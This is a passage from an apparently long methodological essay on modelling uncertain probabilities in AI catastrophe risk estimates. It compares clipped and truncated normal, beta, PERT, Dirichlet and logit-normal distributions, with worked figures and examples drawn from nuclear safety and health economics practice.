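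PyNN, a package for simulating networks of neurons, has a function called `normal_clipped` that actually redraws out-of-range values. A separate function, `normal_clipped_to_boundary`, moves them to the nearest bound. The developers recommend against it in a code comment and say they included it because some published models use it. In the statistical language R, R Documentation's *rnorm_truncated* describes a function that discards impossible draws and samples again, while R Documentation's *rnorm_truncated2* describes a faster version that, despite its name, resets them to the bounds. R Documentation's *ra_truncate* describes a function that can drop impossible values, move them to the bounds or replace them with values resampled from inside the range. By default it drops them, so two steps that started with 1,000 draws each can end up with lists of different lengths.

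Some engineers call a clipped distribution "rectified", and the term for it in PreliZ, a Python package for working with probability distributions, is "censored".

Some programs also make it easy to set the wrong bounds. BrainPy, a package for modelling the brain, takes bounds as numbers of standard deviations from the mean, so the correct entries for the 10% step are −1 and 9. Entering 0 and 1 would produce only draws between 10% and 20%, with a mean of 14.6%. Lumivero's *Truncation Settings*, a help page for the risk-analysis program @RISK, shows that order matters when a user both truncates and shifts a distribution. With a minimum of 5 and a shift of 3, the lowest possible value is 8 if the program truncates first and 5 if it shifts first. Similarly, truncating a probability at 1 and then adding five percentage points would allow values up to 105%.

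*Be Aware*, a page from Oracle's manual for the simulation program Crystal Ball, explains that a normal distribution with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000 no longer has that mean or standard deviation after truncation. Similarly, if a user defines a distribution by its 10th and 90th percentiles and then truncates it, the actual percentiles will differ from the ones entered. The "Mean" field still shows the mean of the untruncated distribution, so Oracle suggests displaying a line on the chart at the actual mean.

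### Shifted means and lost spread

Cutting a normal distribution raises the mean when the nearer bound is 0 and lowers it when the nearer bound is 1. For a step entered as 80% with a standard deviation of 20 points, clipping gives a mean of 78.3% and truncation gives 74.3%. These errors look tolerable for one step, but they compound. Multiplying six such steps gives 23.1% with clipping and 16.8% with truncation, compared with 26.2% using the entered 80%.

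Modellers who widen their inputs out of humility make the error worse:

| Standard deviation entered for each of six 80% steps | Product of the clipped means | Product of the truncated means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 26.0% | 25.1% |
| 20 points | 23.1% | 16.8% |
| 40 points | 14.4% | 5.8% |

The intended answer is 26.2% in every row. As the standard deviation grows, both means approach 50% and the product approaches 1.6%. The estimates fall entirely because of the bounds, but a reader might mistake this for a finding about AI risk.

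When the steps are unlikely, cutting off the distributions makes the product too high instead of too low. Six steps with probabilities of 10% each should multiply to one in a million. With standard deviations of 10 percentage points, clipping gives 1.6 in a million and truncation gives 4.6 in a million.

The shifts partly cancel in a chain that mixes likely and unlikely steps. Giving each of Carlsmith's six steps a standard deviation of 20 percentage points lowers the product from 5.1% to 4.7% with clipping and to 4.1% with truncation. Most of the drop comes from the last step, which Carlsmith put at 95%. About 40% of its draws land above 1, so its mean falls to 89.3% with clipping and 82.1% with truncation.

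Cutting off the distribution also narrows it. If a step is entered at 80% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 17.3 points after clipping and 15.9 after truncation. This makes the reported range of results too narrow. It can also change the mean risk if several steps share one uncertain probability or the same danger recurs every year.

A modeller can bring the actual mean back to 80% by entering a mean of 90.4% instead of 80% before truncating, but this shrinks the standard deviation further, to 13.9 points. No truncated normal on the range from 0 to 1 has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 20 points, because a truncated normal's standard deviation is always smaller than the distance from its mean to either bound. A clipped normal can match both figures, but only if about 27% of its draws are exactly 100%.

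### Spikes of false certainty

A draw clipped to 1 means the step is certain to happen. In the six-step example, each step has a 15.9% chance of being clipped to 1, so 65% of runs treat at least one step as certain. If a second-order distribution describes how a modeller's belief might change, the spike at 1 represents a 15.9% chance of becoming completely sure, which few people mean when they say "80%, give or take 20 points".

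Such spikes make sense for some quantities. Palmer, Hill and Scheding (2016), in *Methods for Stochastic Collection and Replenishment (SCAR) optimisation for persistent autonomy*, derived the mean and variance of a clipped normal to predict fuel levels in mining and farm vehicles. A tank can't hold less than nothing or more than its capacity. If a vehicle would have used more fuel than it had, its tank is empty, so a spike at 0 is correct. A reader of Cook's article also suggested clipping for daily rainfall, which is exactly zero on many days.

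It can also make sense to put weight at 0, if the modeller thinks the step may be impossible. Squigglepy has a separate function, `zero_inflated`, which lets the user choose how much weight to put there. With clipping, the mean and standard deviation determine the weight. For a step with a mean probability of 10%, reducing the standard deviation from 10 percentage points to 5 lowers the weight at 0 from 15.9% to 2.3%, even if the modeller has learned nothing about whether the step is possible.

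When a model multiplies the probabilities of several steps, a zero at any step also makes the whole product zero. If one step is a clipped normal with a mean and standard deviation of 10%, at least 15.9% of runs give zero risk, regardless of the other steps. With six such steps, 65% of runs give zero, so clipping makes the median risk zero even though it also makes the mean risk 62% too high, as calculated above. If the six steps are instead conditions that must all hold for safety, catastrophe is certain in those 65% of runs.

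Spikes can also interfere with modelling dependence between steps. Squigglepy correlates inputs by rearranging their draws, and it stops with an error if fewer than 70% of an input's draws are distinct. The 95% step in the Carlsmith example would cause this error because 40% of its draws are identical. Truncation avoids the repeated values but can weaken the correlation, because redrawing one step's value separately breaks its link to the other steps' values. *Special probabilistic functions*, part of the documentation for the modelling program Analytica, describes how the program avoids this problem. Analytica generates a new sample within the bounds and keeps the original rank order, so the run with the highest draw before truncation still has the highest draw afterwards.

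### Logarithms and arbitrary floors

The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a calculation that takes logs of draws clipped to 0 will fail or return nonsense. A single zero also makes a geometric mean zero. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used for the headline result, is undefined if the values include both 0% and 100%, because their odds are zero and infinity.

Zeros can occur even when the means are far above 0. In the example with six 80% steps, each mean is four standard deviations above 0, and only about one draw in 30,000 is 0 or lower. But 5,000 runs involve 30,000 draws, so there is a 61% chance that at least one run gives a product of exactly zero.

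Modellers sometimes prevent this by clipping at 1% and 99% instead of 0 and 1, much as Bates did with survey answers. This keeps the logarithms finite, but the choice of floor can then determine the result. Suppose a model multiplies six steps, each with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 18% of each step's draws fall below 1%, and a 1% floor raises them all to 1%. Lowering the floor to 0.1% reduces the arithmetic mean of the product by about 8%, but it reduces the geometric mean by a factor of about ten. A 1% floor also overstates the probability of rare events, by a factor of 100 if the true chance of an accident is one in 10,000.

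### Smoothed plots

A clipped distribution can look ordinary on a chart because smoothing can hide the spikes at 0 and 1. Analysts often plot smooth curves with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every sampled value and adds the curves up. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this method to show the uncertainty in total annual risk for nine attack scenarios at three levels of AI capability. Its model samples probabilities from beta distributions, so its inputs have no clipping spikes.

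The smoothing would turn each spike in a clipped normal into a rounded hump. For the 10% step, half of the spike at 0 would spread below 0, so about 8% of the draws would again appear to be negative probabilities. If the chart's axis started at 0, that half would be hidden, and the rest could look like a slightly thick lower tail. A cumulative plot, which shows the share of draws at or below each value, avoids this problem because a spike appears as a vertical jump. Reporting the share of draws at exactly 0 and 1 is even simpler.

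### Branches that don't add up

Some models have a branch for each possible outcome, and the branch probabilities must sum to 1. Drawing them from normal distributions cut off at 0 and 1 often breaks this rule. Suppose a model has three branches with estimated probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the modeller draws the first two and gives the third the remainder. If the draws are 88% and 17%, the third branch gets −5%. Clipping it to 0 brings the total to 105%.

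Drawing all three separately doesn't solve the problem. With standard deviations of 10 points, the three means sum to 101.6% after clipping and 105.2% after truncation, because the two small branches gain more than the large one loses. The usual fix is to divide each draw by the total for that run, and Squigglepy has a `normalize` function for this. The branches then sum to 1, but their means shift again. In the truncated version, the mean of the 80% branch falls to about 76%.

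### When a normal distribution is reasonable

A normal distribution can still suit a proportion that someone has measured well. If a test has a true failure rate of p and researchers run it n times independently, the measured rate varies around p with a standard deviation of about √(p(1−p)/n). By the central limit theorem, this variation approaches a normal distribution as n grows. If an AI system fails 400 out of 1,000 trials, the estimate is 40% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Zero is then about 26 standard deviations away, and 1 is even further, so almost no draws will need cutting off.

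Oguz and Roiz (2017), in *Why Isn't It the Norm to Use Normal in PSA?*, made a stronger version of this case for health economics, where analysts run simulations to see how uncertain inputs affect the estimated value of a treatment. They argued that modellers are wrong to use beta distributions for average probabilities and gamma distributions for average costs, because the average of a large enough sample follows a normal distribution whatever quantity is being averaged. In their simulations, switching to the normal changed the calculated probability that a treatment was cost-effective.

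They are right about large samples, but their argument gives little reason to avoid the beta distribution. A beta distribution built from 400 failures and 600 passes also has a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the two curves almost coincide. The choice matters when data are scarce, and the normal distribution does badly in that case. Two failures in 20 trials give an estimate of 10% with a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so 6.8% of draws are negative. No failures in 20 trials give a standard deviation of zero, which would mean the researchers were certain the system never fails.

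Rarer events require larger samples. To keep 0 at least three standard deviations below the estimate, n must be at least 9(1−p)/p, which is 81 trials for a rate of 10%, 891 for 1% and about 9,000 for 0.1%.

Few steps in a model of AI catastrophe come with data like this. Even when such data exist for a failure rate, the formula covers only sampling error. It doesn't cover uncertainty about whether the system will behave in real use as it did in the test, which may be the larger uncertainty.

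The other defence, which applies to judgements as well as data, is that cutting the distribution is harmless when both bounds are several standard deviations from the mean, because almost none of the distribution lies outside them. The table gives the size of the shift when one bound is near the mean and the other is much further away.

| Distance from the mean to the nearer bound | Draws beyond it | Shift in the mean from clipping | Shift in the mean from truncation |
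|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 0.083 standard deviations | 0.288 standard deviations |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 0.008 | 0.055 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

If a step's mean is three standard deviations from the nearest bound and its standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the cutoff would move the mean by no more than 0.04 points, which is trivial compared with disagreements about AI. But clipping would still put about 13 of every 10,000 draws at the bound, and a single draw at 0 makes the geometric mean 0.

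### A check before using one

A modeller can find most of these problems in a few minutes:

1. Divide the distance from the mean to each bound by the standard deviation. If either result is below 3, use a different distribution.
2. Draw 100,000 values with the same software and settings as the model. Count how many are exactly 0, exactly 1 or outside the range.
3. Compare the mean, standard deviation and 90% interval of those draws with the intended ones.
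4. If the steps are independent, multiply their intended means and compare the result with the mean of the simulated products.

When the standard deviation is 20 points, clipping lowers the mean of an 80% step by 1.7 points. With 100,000 draws, random error in that mean is only about 0.05 points, so the drop would be too large to be mistaken for random error.

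## The beta distribution

A beta distribution is the usual replacement for a normal distribution that would extend below 0 or above 1. It covers only the range from 0 to 1, and a modeller can give it any mean in between, so it avoids the shifts in the mean that clipping and truncation cause. For six independent steps, each with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, beta distributions give the intended mean product of 26.2%. The two parameters can also be read as counts of imagined trials, which makes it easier to notice when a distribution is narrower than anyone's knowledge justifies.

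### Successes and failures

The density of Beta(α, β) at a probability p is:

f(p) = pᵅ⁻¹(1−p)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β)

Both parameters must be above 0, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total area 1.

| | Formula | For Beta(2, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, m | α/(α+β) | 20% |
| Variance | m(1−m)/(α+β+1) | 0.0145, a standard deviation of 12.1 points |
| Mode, the highest point of the curve | (α−1)/(α+β−2), if α and β are both above 1 | 12.5% |

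Roughly, Beta(2, 8) describes the belief of someone who has watched ten trials and seen the event happen twice. Statisticians call α the number of successes and β the number of failures, where a success is any trial in which the event happened, even if it was a disaster.

If the event happens x times in n new trials, we add x to α and n − x to β, so Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + x, β + n − x). For a given p, the chance of seeing those data is proportional to pˣ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the old density by that chance, so the exponents add. For example, three successes in five new trials turn Beta(2, 8) into Beta(5, 10), which raises the mean from 20% to 33%. The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean of 20%, which counts as ten trials, and the observed rate of 60%, which counts as five.

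Because the exponents are one lower than the parameters, it is easy to subtract the one twice by mistake. The blog Healthcare Economist does this in an example about r deaths among n patients, giving the updated parameters as α + r − 1 and β + n − r − 1. That formula would leave out one success and one failure at every update.

The counts also depend on the prior, the distribution held before any data arrive. Reading α and β as complete counts assumes starting from Beta(0, 0), the Haldane prior. Zio (2026), in *Non informative Priors MN 2026*, points out that the area under this prior is infinite and that it leads to a proper distribution only once the data include at least one success and one failure. Two common alternatives are the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). After 20 trials with no successes, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 2.4% and the flat prior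 gives 4.5%, nearly twice as much. Both are more sensible than the normal formula, which gives a standard deviation of zero for the same data.

In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) class the Jeffreys prior as a pessimistic way to handle a record with no failures. They say that borrowing data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results.

### From a mean and standard deviation to α and β

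Modellers more often start from a mean m and a standard deviation s. Rearranging the variance formula gives the number of imagined trials, N, and the mean then divides them:

N = m(1−m)/s² − 1, α = mN, β = (1−m)N

For a step with a mean and standard deviation of 0.10, N is 0.09/0.01 − 1 = 8. The distribution is therefore Beta(0.8, 7.2), equivalent to 0.8 successes in eight imagined trials. Its mean is exactly 10%, as entered, its median is 6.8%, and its 90% interval runs from 0.3% to 30.6%.

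Converting a mean and variance into a beta distribution takes only a little arithmetic, but professionals sometimes get it wrong. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found an error in this conversion when it reviewed an industry group's failure estimates for portable backup equipment. The group had also used its data to modify the prior and then updated that prior on the same data.

The conversion fails if s² is m(1−m) or more. For example, a mean of 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points gives N = 0. The only distribution between 0 and 1 with that mean and standard deviation has 80% of its weight at exactly 1 and 20% at exactly 0, so someone who enters 40 points to show they are unsure of the probability has described a step that is either certain or impossible.

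### Checking for overconfidence

Narrow ranges imply a surprising amount of evidence. For example, a beta distribution with a 90% interval from 5% to 10% corresponds to about 290 imagined trials.

| 90% interval | Approximate distribution | Imagined trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | Beta(21, 270) | 290 |
| 40% to 60% | Beta(33, 33) | 67 |
| 0.3% to 31% | Beta(0.8, 7.2) | 8 |
| 20% to 80% | Beta(3.3, 3.3) | 6 or 7 |

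No step in Carlsmith's argument has even one comparable case behind it, let alone 290. In *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, Kantor (2019) raises the same doubt about estimates of terrorism risk. A beta distribution looks like a definite range only when α and β are high, and Kantor doubts that such values match how uncertain experts think they are.

People can be confident about a probability without running many trials. Most people are sure that an ordinary coin is close to fair because they understand how coins work. A modeller who claims similar knowledge about AI can test the claim by imagining that the step happened in all of ten newly discovered comparable cases. The mean of Beta(21, 270) would rise from 7.2% to 10.3%, while the mean of Beta(0.8, 7.2) would rise from 10% to 60%. A modeller who would abandon an estimate of 7% after seeing those ten cases is less certain than a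 range of 5% to 10% implies.

For very unlikely events, the number of imagined successes, α, is a better guide to an estimate's precision than the total number of trials. This is because the ratio of standard deviation to mean is about 1/√α when probabilities are small. For example, Beta(0.5, 499.5) is equivalent to 500 trials, but its standard deviation is 1.4 times its mean of 0.1%.

### Fitting to percentiles

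Experts often state percentiles instead of a mean and standard deviation. Two percentiles determine a beta distribution, though software has to find it by numerical search. With three or more, usually no beta distribution matches them all exactly, and the standard method is least squares. For each stated value, the software compares the share of the candidate distribution below that value with the share the expert specified. It squares the differences, adds them up and looks for the α and β with the smallest total.

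Suppose an expert gives a 5th percentile of 1%, a median of 10% and a 95th percentile of 40%. Beta(1, 6) has 5.9%, 46.9% and 95.3% of its weight below those three values. These differ from the targets of 5%, 50% and 95% by 0.9, 3.1 and 0.3 percentage points, and the squares of these errors total 10.7. Beta(1, 6.5) reduces the total to 3.8, and the search continues adjusting both parameters to reduce it further.

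A fit with a small total error can still differ from the expert's judgments in ways that matter to the expert. Beta(1, 6.5) has a 5th percentile of 0.8% and a 95th percentile of 37%, whereas the expert gave 1% and 40%. Its mean is 13.3%, which the expert never gave. The estimated risk depends on that mean, so an analyst should report it back to the expert along with the fitted percentiles.

*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) recommends two tools, SHELF and MATCH, which show the expert the fitted curve immediately. This feedback helps, but Kantor warns that an expert may accept a curve just to move on to the next question.

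### Most likely values and the PERT distribution

Some tools fit a beta distribution using its most likely value, or mode. Ausvet's *Estimation of alpha and beta parameters for prior Beta distributions*, a calculator for disease researchers, uses the mode and the 5th or 95th percentile. This can work when α and β are both above 1. If α is 1 or less and β is above 1, the curve is highest at 0 and the mode formula no longer applies. For example, the formula gives −3.3% for Beta(0.8, 7.2).

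Beta(0.8, 7.2) has a mean of 10%, but its density is highest at 0%. Few people with this belief about a step would call 0% the most likely value. Suppose someone instead gives 5% as the most likely value and about 30% as the 95th percentile. The beta distribution fitted to those answers is roughly Beta(1.5, 10.5), which has a mean of 12.5%. If six independent steps were all shifted this way, the mean of their product would be about 3.8 times what it should be.

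The PERT distribution, named after a project-planning method, also starts from the most likely value. It is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with the mode at m:

α = 1 + 4(m−a)/(b−a), β = 1 + 4(b−m)/(b−a)

The mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. The two parameters always add up to 6, so the user can move the peak and the limits but can't set how tightly the distribution is concentrated around the peak. Some programs offer a modified version that lets the user replace the 4 with another number.

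The three inputs are appealing because people can be asked for them directly. Kantor describes interviews that ask for the most likely value, the highest it could reasonably be and the lowest it could possibly be. If an expert answers 40%, 80% and 20%, the PERT distribution has a mean of 43.3% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. An ordinary beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would correspond to about 19 imagined trials. PERT treats 80% as an absolute limit, although the expert was asked only for the highest reasonable value.

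Setting the limits at 0 and 1 avoids ruling anything out, but for unlikely steps it raises the mean far above the expert's most likely value. If that value is 1%, the mean is (0 + 0.04 + 1)/6, or 17.3%, because the formula gives the upper limit a fixed weight of one-sixth, however implausible that limit is.

### Curves that rise without limit

The two parameters determine the shape of the curve.

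| Parameters | Shape |
|---|---|
| α and β both above 1 | A single peak between 0 and 1 |
| α and β both equal to 1 | Flat |
| α below 1, β at least 1 | Rises without limit towards 0 |
| α at least 1, β below 1 | Rises without limit towards 1 |
| α and β both below 1 | A U, rising without limit at both ends |

The tall part of the curve contains a limited amount of probability, even though its density is unlimited, because it is very narrow. Beta(0.8, 7.2) has 12.6% of its weight below 1% and 2% below 0.1%. Unlike a clipped normal, it has no lump at exactly 0, so the step is never impossible in a run of the model.

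Zio notes that as α and β both shrink towards 0, all the weight moves to 0 and 1. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), 6% of the weight is below 1% and another 6% is above 99%. With Beta(0.1, 0.1), each share is 32%.

A modeller may suspect that a step is practically impossible for some reason not yet discovered, which would justify putting a lot of probability near 0. A U-shaped distribution suits a question where research could move the probability close to either 0 or 1. For example, someone might think that safe AI systems will turn out to be either barely harder to build than unsafe ones or much harder, with little chance of anything in between.

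Often, though, the shape is a side effect of converting a mean and standard deviation into beta parameters. The density of a beta distribution with mean m rises without limit near 0 whenever the standard deviation is above m√((1−m)/(1+m)), which is close to the mean when the mean is small. For a step with a mean of 10%, the threshold is 9.05 points, so raising the standard deviation from 9 points to 10 makes the density unbounded there, even though the modeller has made no new judgement about very low values. Likewise, a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 20 points give Beta(2.4, 0.6), which has 11% of its weight above 99%. Clipping puts 15.9% at exactly 100%, so the beta distribution corrects the mean but still gives near-certainty almost as much weight.

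A modeller can find out which case applies by checking the tail. If the fitted curve gives a 12.6% chance that the step's probability is below 1%, the modeller should be willing to defend that number independently of the curve. If not, a smaller standard deviation or another family of distributions would fit the modeller's belief better. The logit-normal, for instance, treats very low probabilities quite differently.

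### More than two outcomes

The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta to several branches whose probabilities must sum to 1. It has one parameter per branch, α₁ to αₖ, and these sum to A. The probability of branch i has a mean of αᵢ/A and follows a Beta(αᵢ, A − αᵢ) distribution. As before, updating adds each outcome's count to its branch's parameter.

Draws from a Dirichlet distribution always sum to 1. For branches of 80%, 10% and 10%, Dirichlet(6.4, 0.8, 0.8) also keeps the intended means. However, once the means are fixed, the sum of the parameters, here 8, determines the spread of every branch, so a modeller can't set each one separately. In this example, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for each small branch and 13.3 for the large one. Reducing the large branch's standard deviation to 10 points requires a sum of 15, which also reduces that of each small branch to 7.5.

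The restriction matters when someone knows one split much better than another. A modeller might be fairly sure that an AI incident would be minor, but have no idea how the serious ones would divide between accidents and misuse. A sequence of beta distributions can express this:

1. Draw the probability of the minor branch from Beta(50.4, 12.6), which has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points.
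2. Draw the share of the remainder that goes to accidents from Beta(1, 1).
3. Give the rest to misuse.

If the draws are 83% and 30%, the three branches are 83%, 5.1% and 11.9%. Each split has its own number of imagined trials, 63 for the first and two for the second.

*Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (Graziadio and Wilson, 2020) uses conditional beta distributions of this kind to study a home urine test for people with a chronic lung disease. A patient who suspects a flare-up might start treatment at home, see a family doctor or go to hospital, and the probabilities of these choices must sum to 1.

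Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when one cause can disable several components at once. They need to estimate what fraction of failure events involve one component, two components, three components and so on. Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* provides standard priors for these fractions, with separate sets for causes such as design, environment and human error.

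### Nuclear practice

Nuclear risk analysts routinely use the beta distribution for the probability that a component fails when called on. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) contains the distributions that the NRC uses in its models of US nuclear plants. It cites the NRC's parameter-estimation handbook, NUREG/CR-6823, for the estimation methods. Most of its data cover 2006 to 2020.

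Plants recorded 50 failures to open in 165,942 demands on air-operated valves. Ma and colleagues added these counts to the Jeffreys prior, giving Beta(50.5, 166,000). Motor-operated valves had 190 failures in 593,626 demands, but their distribution is Beta(2.48, 7,220). This is equivalent to only about 7,200 trials because the calculation allows for differences between plants. The pooled data are much stronger evidence about the average plant than about any particular one. Similarly, when AI researchers count test results as trials, those results are weaker evidence about a different system or setting than about the one tested.

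Even this industry has gaps in its data, and its best-known way of filling them is the constrained noninformative prior. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, developed it after a study of a backup cooling system. The model combined six failure probabilities, some of which had very little data. One recovery action had never failed in five attempts, and another had failed twice in three. The pooled data for seven years gave a 5.8% chance that the system would fail. But when Atwood analysed each year separately, starting every failure probability from the Jeffreys prior, the estimated chance of system failure was higher than 5.8% in all seven years. The Jeffreys prior has a mean of 50%, and in a year with few observations it pulled every estimate towards 50%.

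Atwood called it "ridiculous" to assume that each part of a safety system fails half the time. Atwood's alternative has a mean chosen by the analyst and is otherwise as uninformative as possible. To derive it, Atwood converted p to the arcsine of √p, a scale on which sampling error is about the same size for every value of p, and took the flattest distribution on that scale with the required mean. This distribution isn't a beta, so Atwood tabulated the beta with the same mean and variance.

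| Chosen mean | α | β | Imagined trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 3.08 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 498 | 498 |

AI risk modellers can make the mistake that Atwood corrected. If they give six independent steps flat distributions to express ignorance, they are in effect asserting a 1.6% risk. But the constrained prior has its own peculiarities; for example, when its mean is 10%, about a third of its weight is below 1%.

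The constrained prior can also be slow to respond to data. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, applied it to a pump with an expected failure probability of 0.1%. If the pump then failed 25 times in 50 attempts, the updated mean would still be only about 5%, because the prior gives almost no weight to high failure rates. The Jeffreys prior would give 50%. Kelly and colleagues also tried a mixture of two beta distributions, one for a pump in normal condition and one for a degraded pump that fails about ten times as often. After ten failures in 50 attempts, the mixture gives a mean of 5.75%, and the constrained prior gives 1.9%. A mixture suits someone who thinks a step is probably very unlikely but might belong to a category with a much higher probability. However, the analyst must choose five parameters.

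The industry has since moved away from some very wide distributions. Ma and colleagues report that the NRC's programme stopped using a simplified version of the constrained prior because it made the final estimates of reactor-core damage too uncertain. The programme also used to override any fitted distribution with α below 0.3, because such distributions were too wide to be credible. It now substitutes a distribution based on the Jeffreys prior when the fitted distribution's 5th percentile is less than 1/10,000 of its mean. In effect, these analysts treat an extreme concentration of probability near 0 as a fault in the fit unless they have a reason to believe it.

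### Health economics and the missing data

Health economists also use beta distributions for probabilities, as software guides such as *Parameterizing Distributions for PSA* recommend. The main professional guidance is *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty*, from a joint task force of ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making. It holds that a model's value lies partly in a precise estimate and partly in examining uncertainty systematically and reporting it responsibly.

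The typical input is a count of patients. If three of 20 patients die, the estimated probability of death is 15%, with a variance of 0.15 × 0.85/20. The beta distribution with this mean and variance is Beta(2.85, 16.15), which is equivalent to 19 imagined trials. This is almost the same as entering the three deaths and 17 survivals directly, so the number of imagined trials is based on the number of patients observed.

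Health economists sometimes have to rely on judgement for new treatments and tests. Graziadio and Wilson had so little data on the urine test that they asked two experts for the probabilities in their model. But those experts could consult published studies of the disease, national patient databases, a local audit and the developer's test results, and thousands of people with the disease had already made the choices in question.

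AI catastrophe models have no such record for most of their steps. Falconer and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a company estimating the chance that its new security system will fail. A breach would be only one observation, and the company would probably change the system afterwards, so the old estimate might no longer apply. They expect a single observation to change the distribution only slightly. That is true of Beta(21, 270), whose mean would rise from 7.2% to 7.5%, but the mean of Beta(0.8, 7.2) would double from 10% to 20%.

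Nuclear and health analysts choose a beta distribution largely because it is easy to update with observed counts. Some AI risk modellers, including Murray and colleagues, fit beta distributions to experts' answers. They have no counts to add, so α and β only encode those answers, and ease of updating is little reason to prefer the beta to another distribution on the same range.

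## The logit-normal distribution

A probability has a logit-normal distribution when its logit is normally distributed. The distribution never produces a value below 0 or above 1, suits a step whose probability might be 2% or 35%, and makes it easy to sample correlated probabilities for different steps. Its main drawback is that neither of its two parameters is the mean, which is the only feature that affects the estimated risk when the steps are independent. Modellers who don't calculate the mean separately can easily enter a higher or lower risk than they intended.

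### From probability to logit and back

The logit of p, ln(p/(1−p)), can be any number, positive or negative. A normal distribution therefore fits on this scale without any cutting. To draw from a logit-normal:

1. Choose a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the logit.
2. Draw x from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
3. Convert x back to a probability, p = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ).

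With μ = −2.20 and σ = 1, a draw of −1.4 becomes 19.8% and a draw of −3.1 becomes 4.3%. Even an extremely unlikely draw of 6 becomes 99.8%.

The density at a probability p is:

f(p) = 1/(σ√(2π) p(1−p)) × exp(−(logit(p) − μ)²/(2σ²))

This is the normal curve evaluated at the logit of p, divided by p(1−p) to allow for the change of scale.

Working in odds is useful because equal differences in probability can matter very unequally. Lowering the probability of a step from 1% to 0.1% divides the risk of catastrophe by ten, while lowering it from 50.9% to 50% hardly changes the risk, though both are reductions of 0.9 percentage points. On the logit scale, the first reduction is 2.3 units and the second is 0.04. *The normal distribution in some constrained sample spaces* (Mateu-Figueras, Pawlowsky-Glahn and Egozcue, 2008) makes the general case that when subtraction isn't the natural way to compare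 percentages, a model built on a different measure of distance can fit better.

A given σ spreads the odds around the median by the same factor, whatever the median is. With σ = 1, the 90% interval runs from the median odds divided by 5.2 to the median odds multiplied by 5.2.

| Median | 90% interval with σ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.2% to 5.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% to 36.5% |
| 50% | 16.2% to 83.8% |
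| 99% | 95.0% to 99.8% |

The logit-normal can also be justified when a modeller's belief will change through many small, separate observations. By Bayes' theorem, if an observation is twice as likely when a step will happen as when it won't, it doubles the odds of the step, which adds 0.69 to the logit whatever the starting probability. The changes from separate observations therefore add up on the logit scale, and sums of many small changes tend to be roughly normal. This argument fails when one finding would settle most of the question, because the possible future beliefs then form two clumps.

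### Fitting two percentiles

The logit transform preserves order, so each percentile of the normal converts to the same percentile of the logit-normal. The median is 1/(1+e^(−μ)), and the 95th percentile is the inverse logit of μ + 1.645σ. Fitting a logit-normal to percentiles therefore requires only a calculator, whereas fitting a beta distribution requires a numerical search.

Suppose a modeller gives a step a median of 10% and a 95th percentile of 36.6%:

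- μ = ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20
- the logit of 36.6% is ln(0.366/0.634) = −0.55
- σ = (−0.55 + 2.20)/1.645 = 1.00

The two answers determine the rest of the curve, including a 5th percentile of 2.1%, which the modeller should check. If the answers are the 5th and 95th percentiles instead, μ is halfway between their logits and σ is the difference between the logits divided by 3.29.

A logit-normal can match all three percentiles if and only if the odds rise by the same factor from the 5th percentile to the median as from the median to the 95th. Answers of 1%, 10% and 40% give odds that rise by a factor of 11 and then 6, so no logit-normal matches all three.

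### Finding the mean

The curve with a median of 10% and σ = 1 has a mean of 13.4% and a mode of 4.3%. If the modeller intended 10% as the probability of the step, this mean is a third too high, and the same error in six independent steps would make the estimated risk nearly six times too high. To get a mean of 10% with the same σ, the modeller would need μ = −2.56, which puts the median at about 7%.

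If an event is rare enough that nearly all of the distribution is close to zero, the mean is about e^(σ²/2) times the median, which is 1.65 times for σ = 1.

The mean of a logit-normal distribution has no general formula in terms of ordinary functions. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, say that statisticians have no default method for calculating it. The simplest approach is numerical integration, which averages 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) over the normal curve. There is also an exact infinite series, but it can fail in practice. Holmes and colleagues tried it on a narrow distribution with μ = 1 and σ = 0.0316, whose mean is 73.1%. After 700 terms the series had reached only 66.8%, and with 750 terms the computer returned an error value. They propose a faster approximation for statistical software, but numerical integration is fast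 enough for a risk model with six steps.

Exact answers exist at special points and are a good test of the software. Pirjol (2026), in *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution*, shows that when μ = −σ², the mean is exactly ½e^(−σ²/2). For μ = −1 and σ = 1, the mean is 30.3%. By symmetry, it is 69.7% for μ = 1 and σ = 1, which Holmes and colleagues also found by numerical integration.

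A modeller who wants to widen the distribution for a step's probability without changing its mean has to search for a new μ at each σ. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* kept μ fixed, so its mean risk changed as the input distributions widened.

### What happens near 0 and 1

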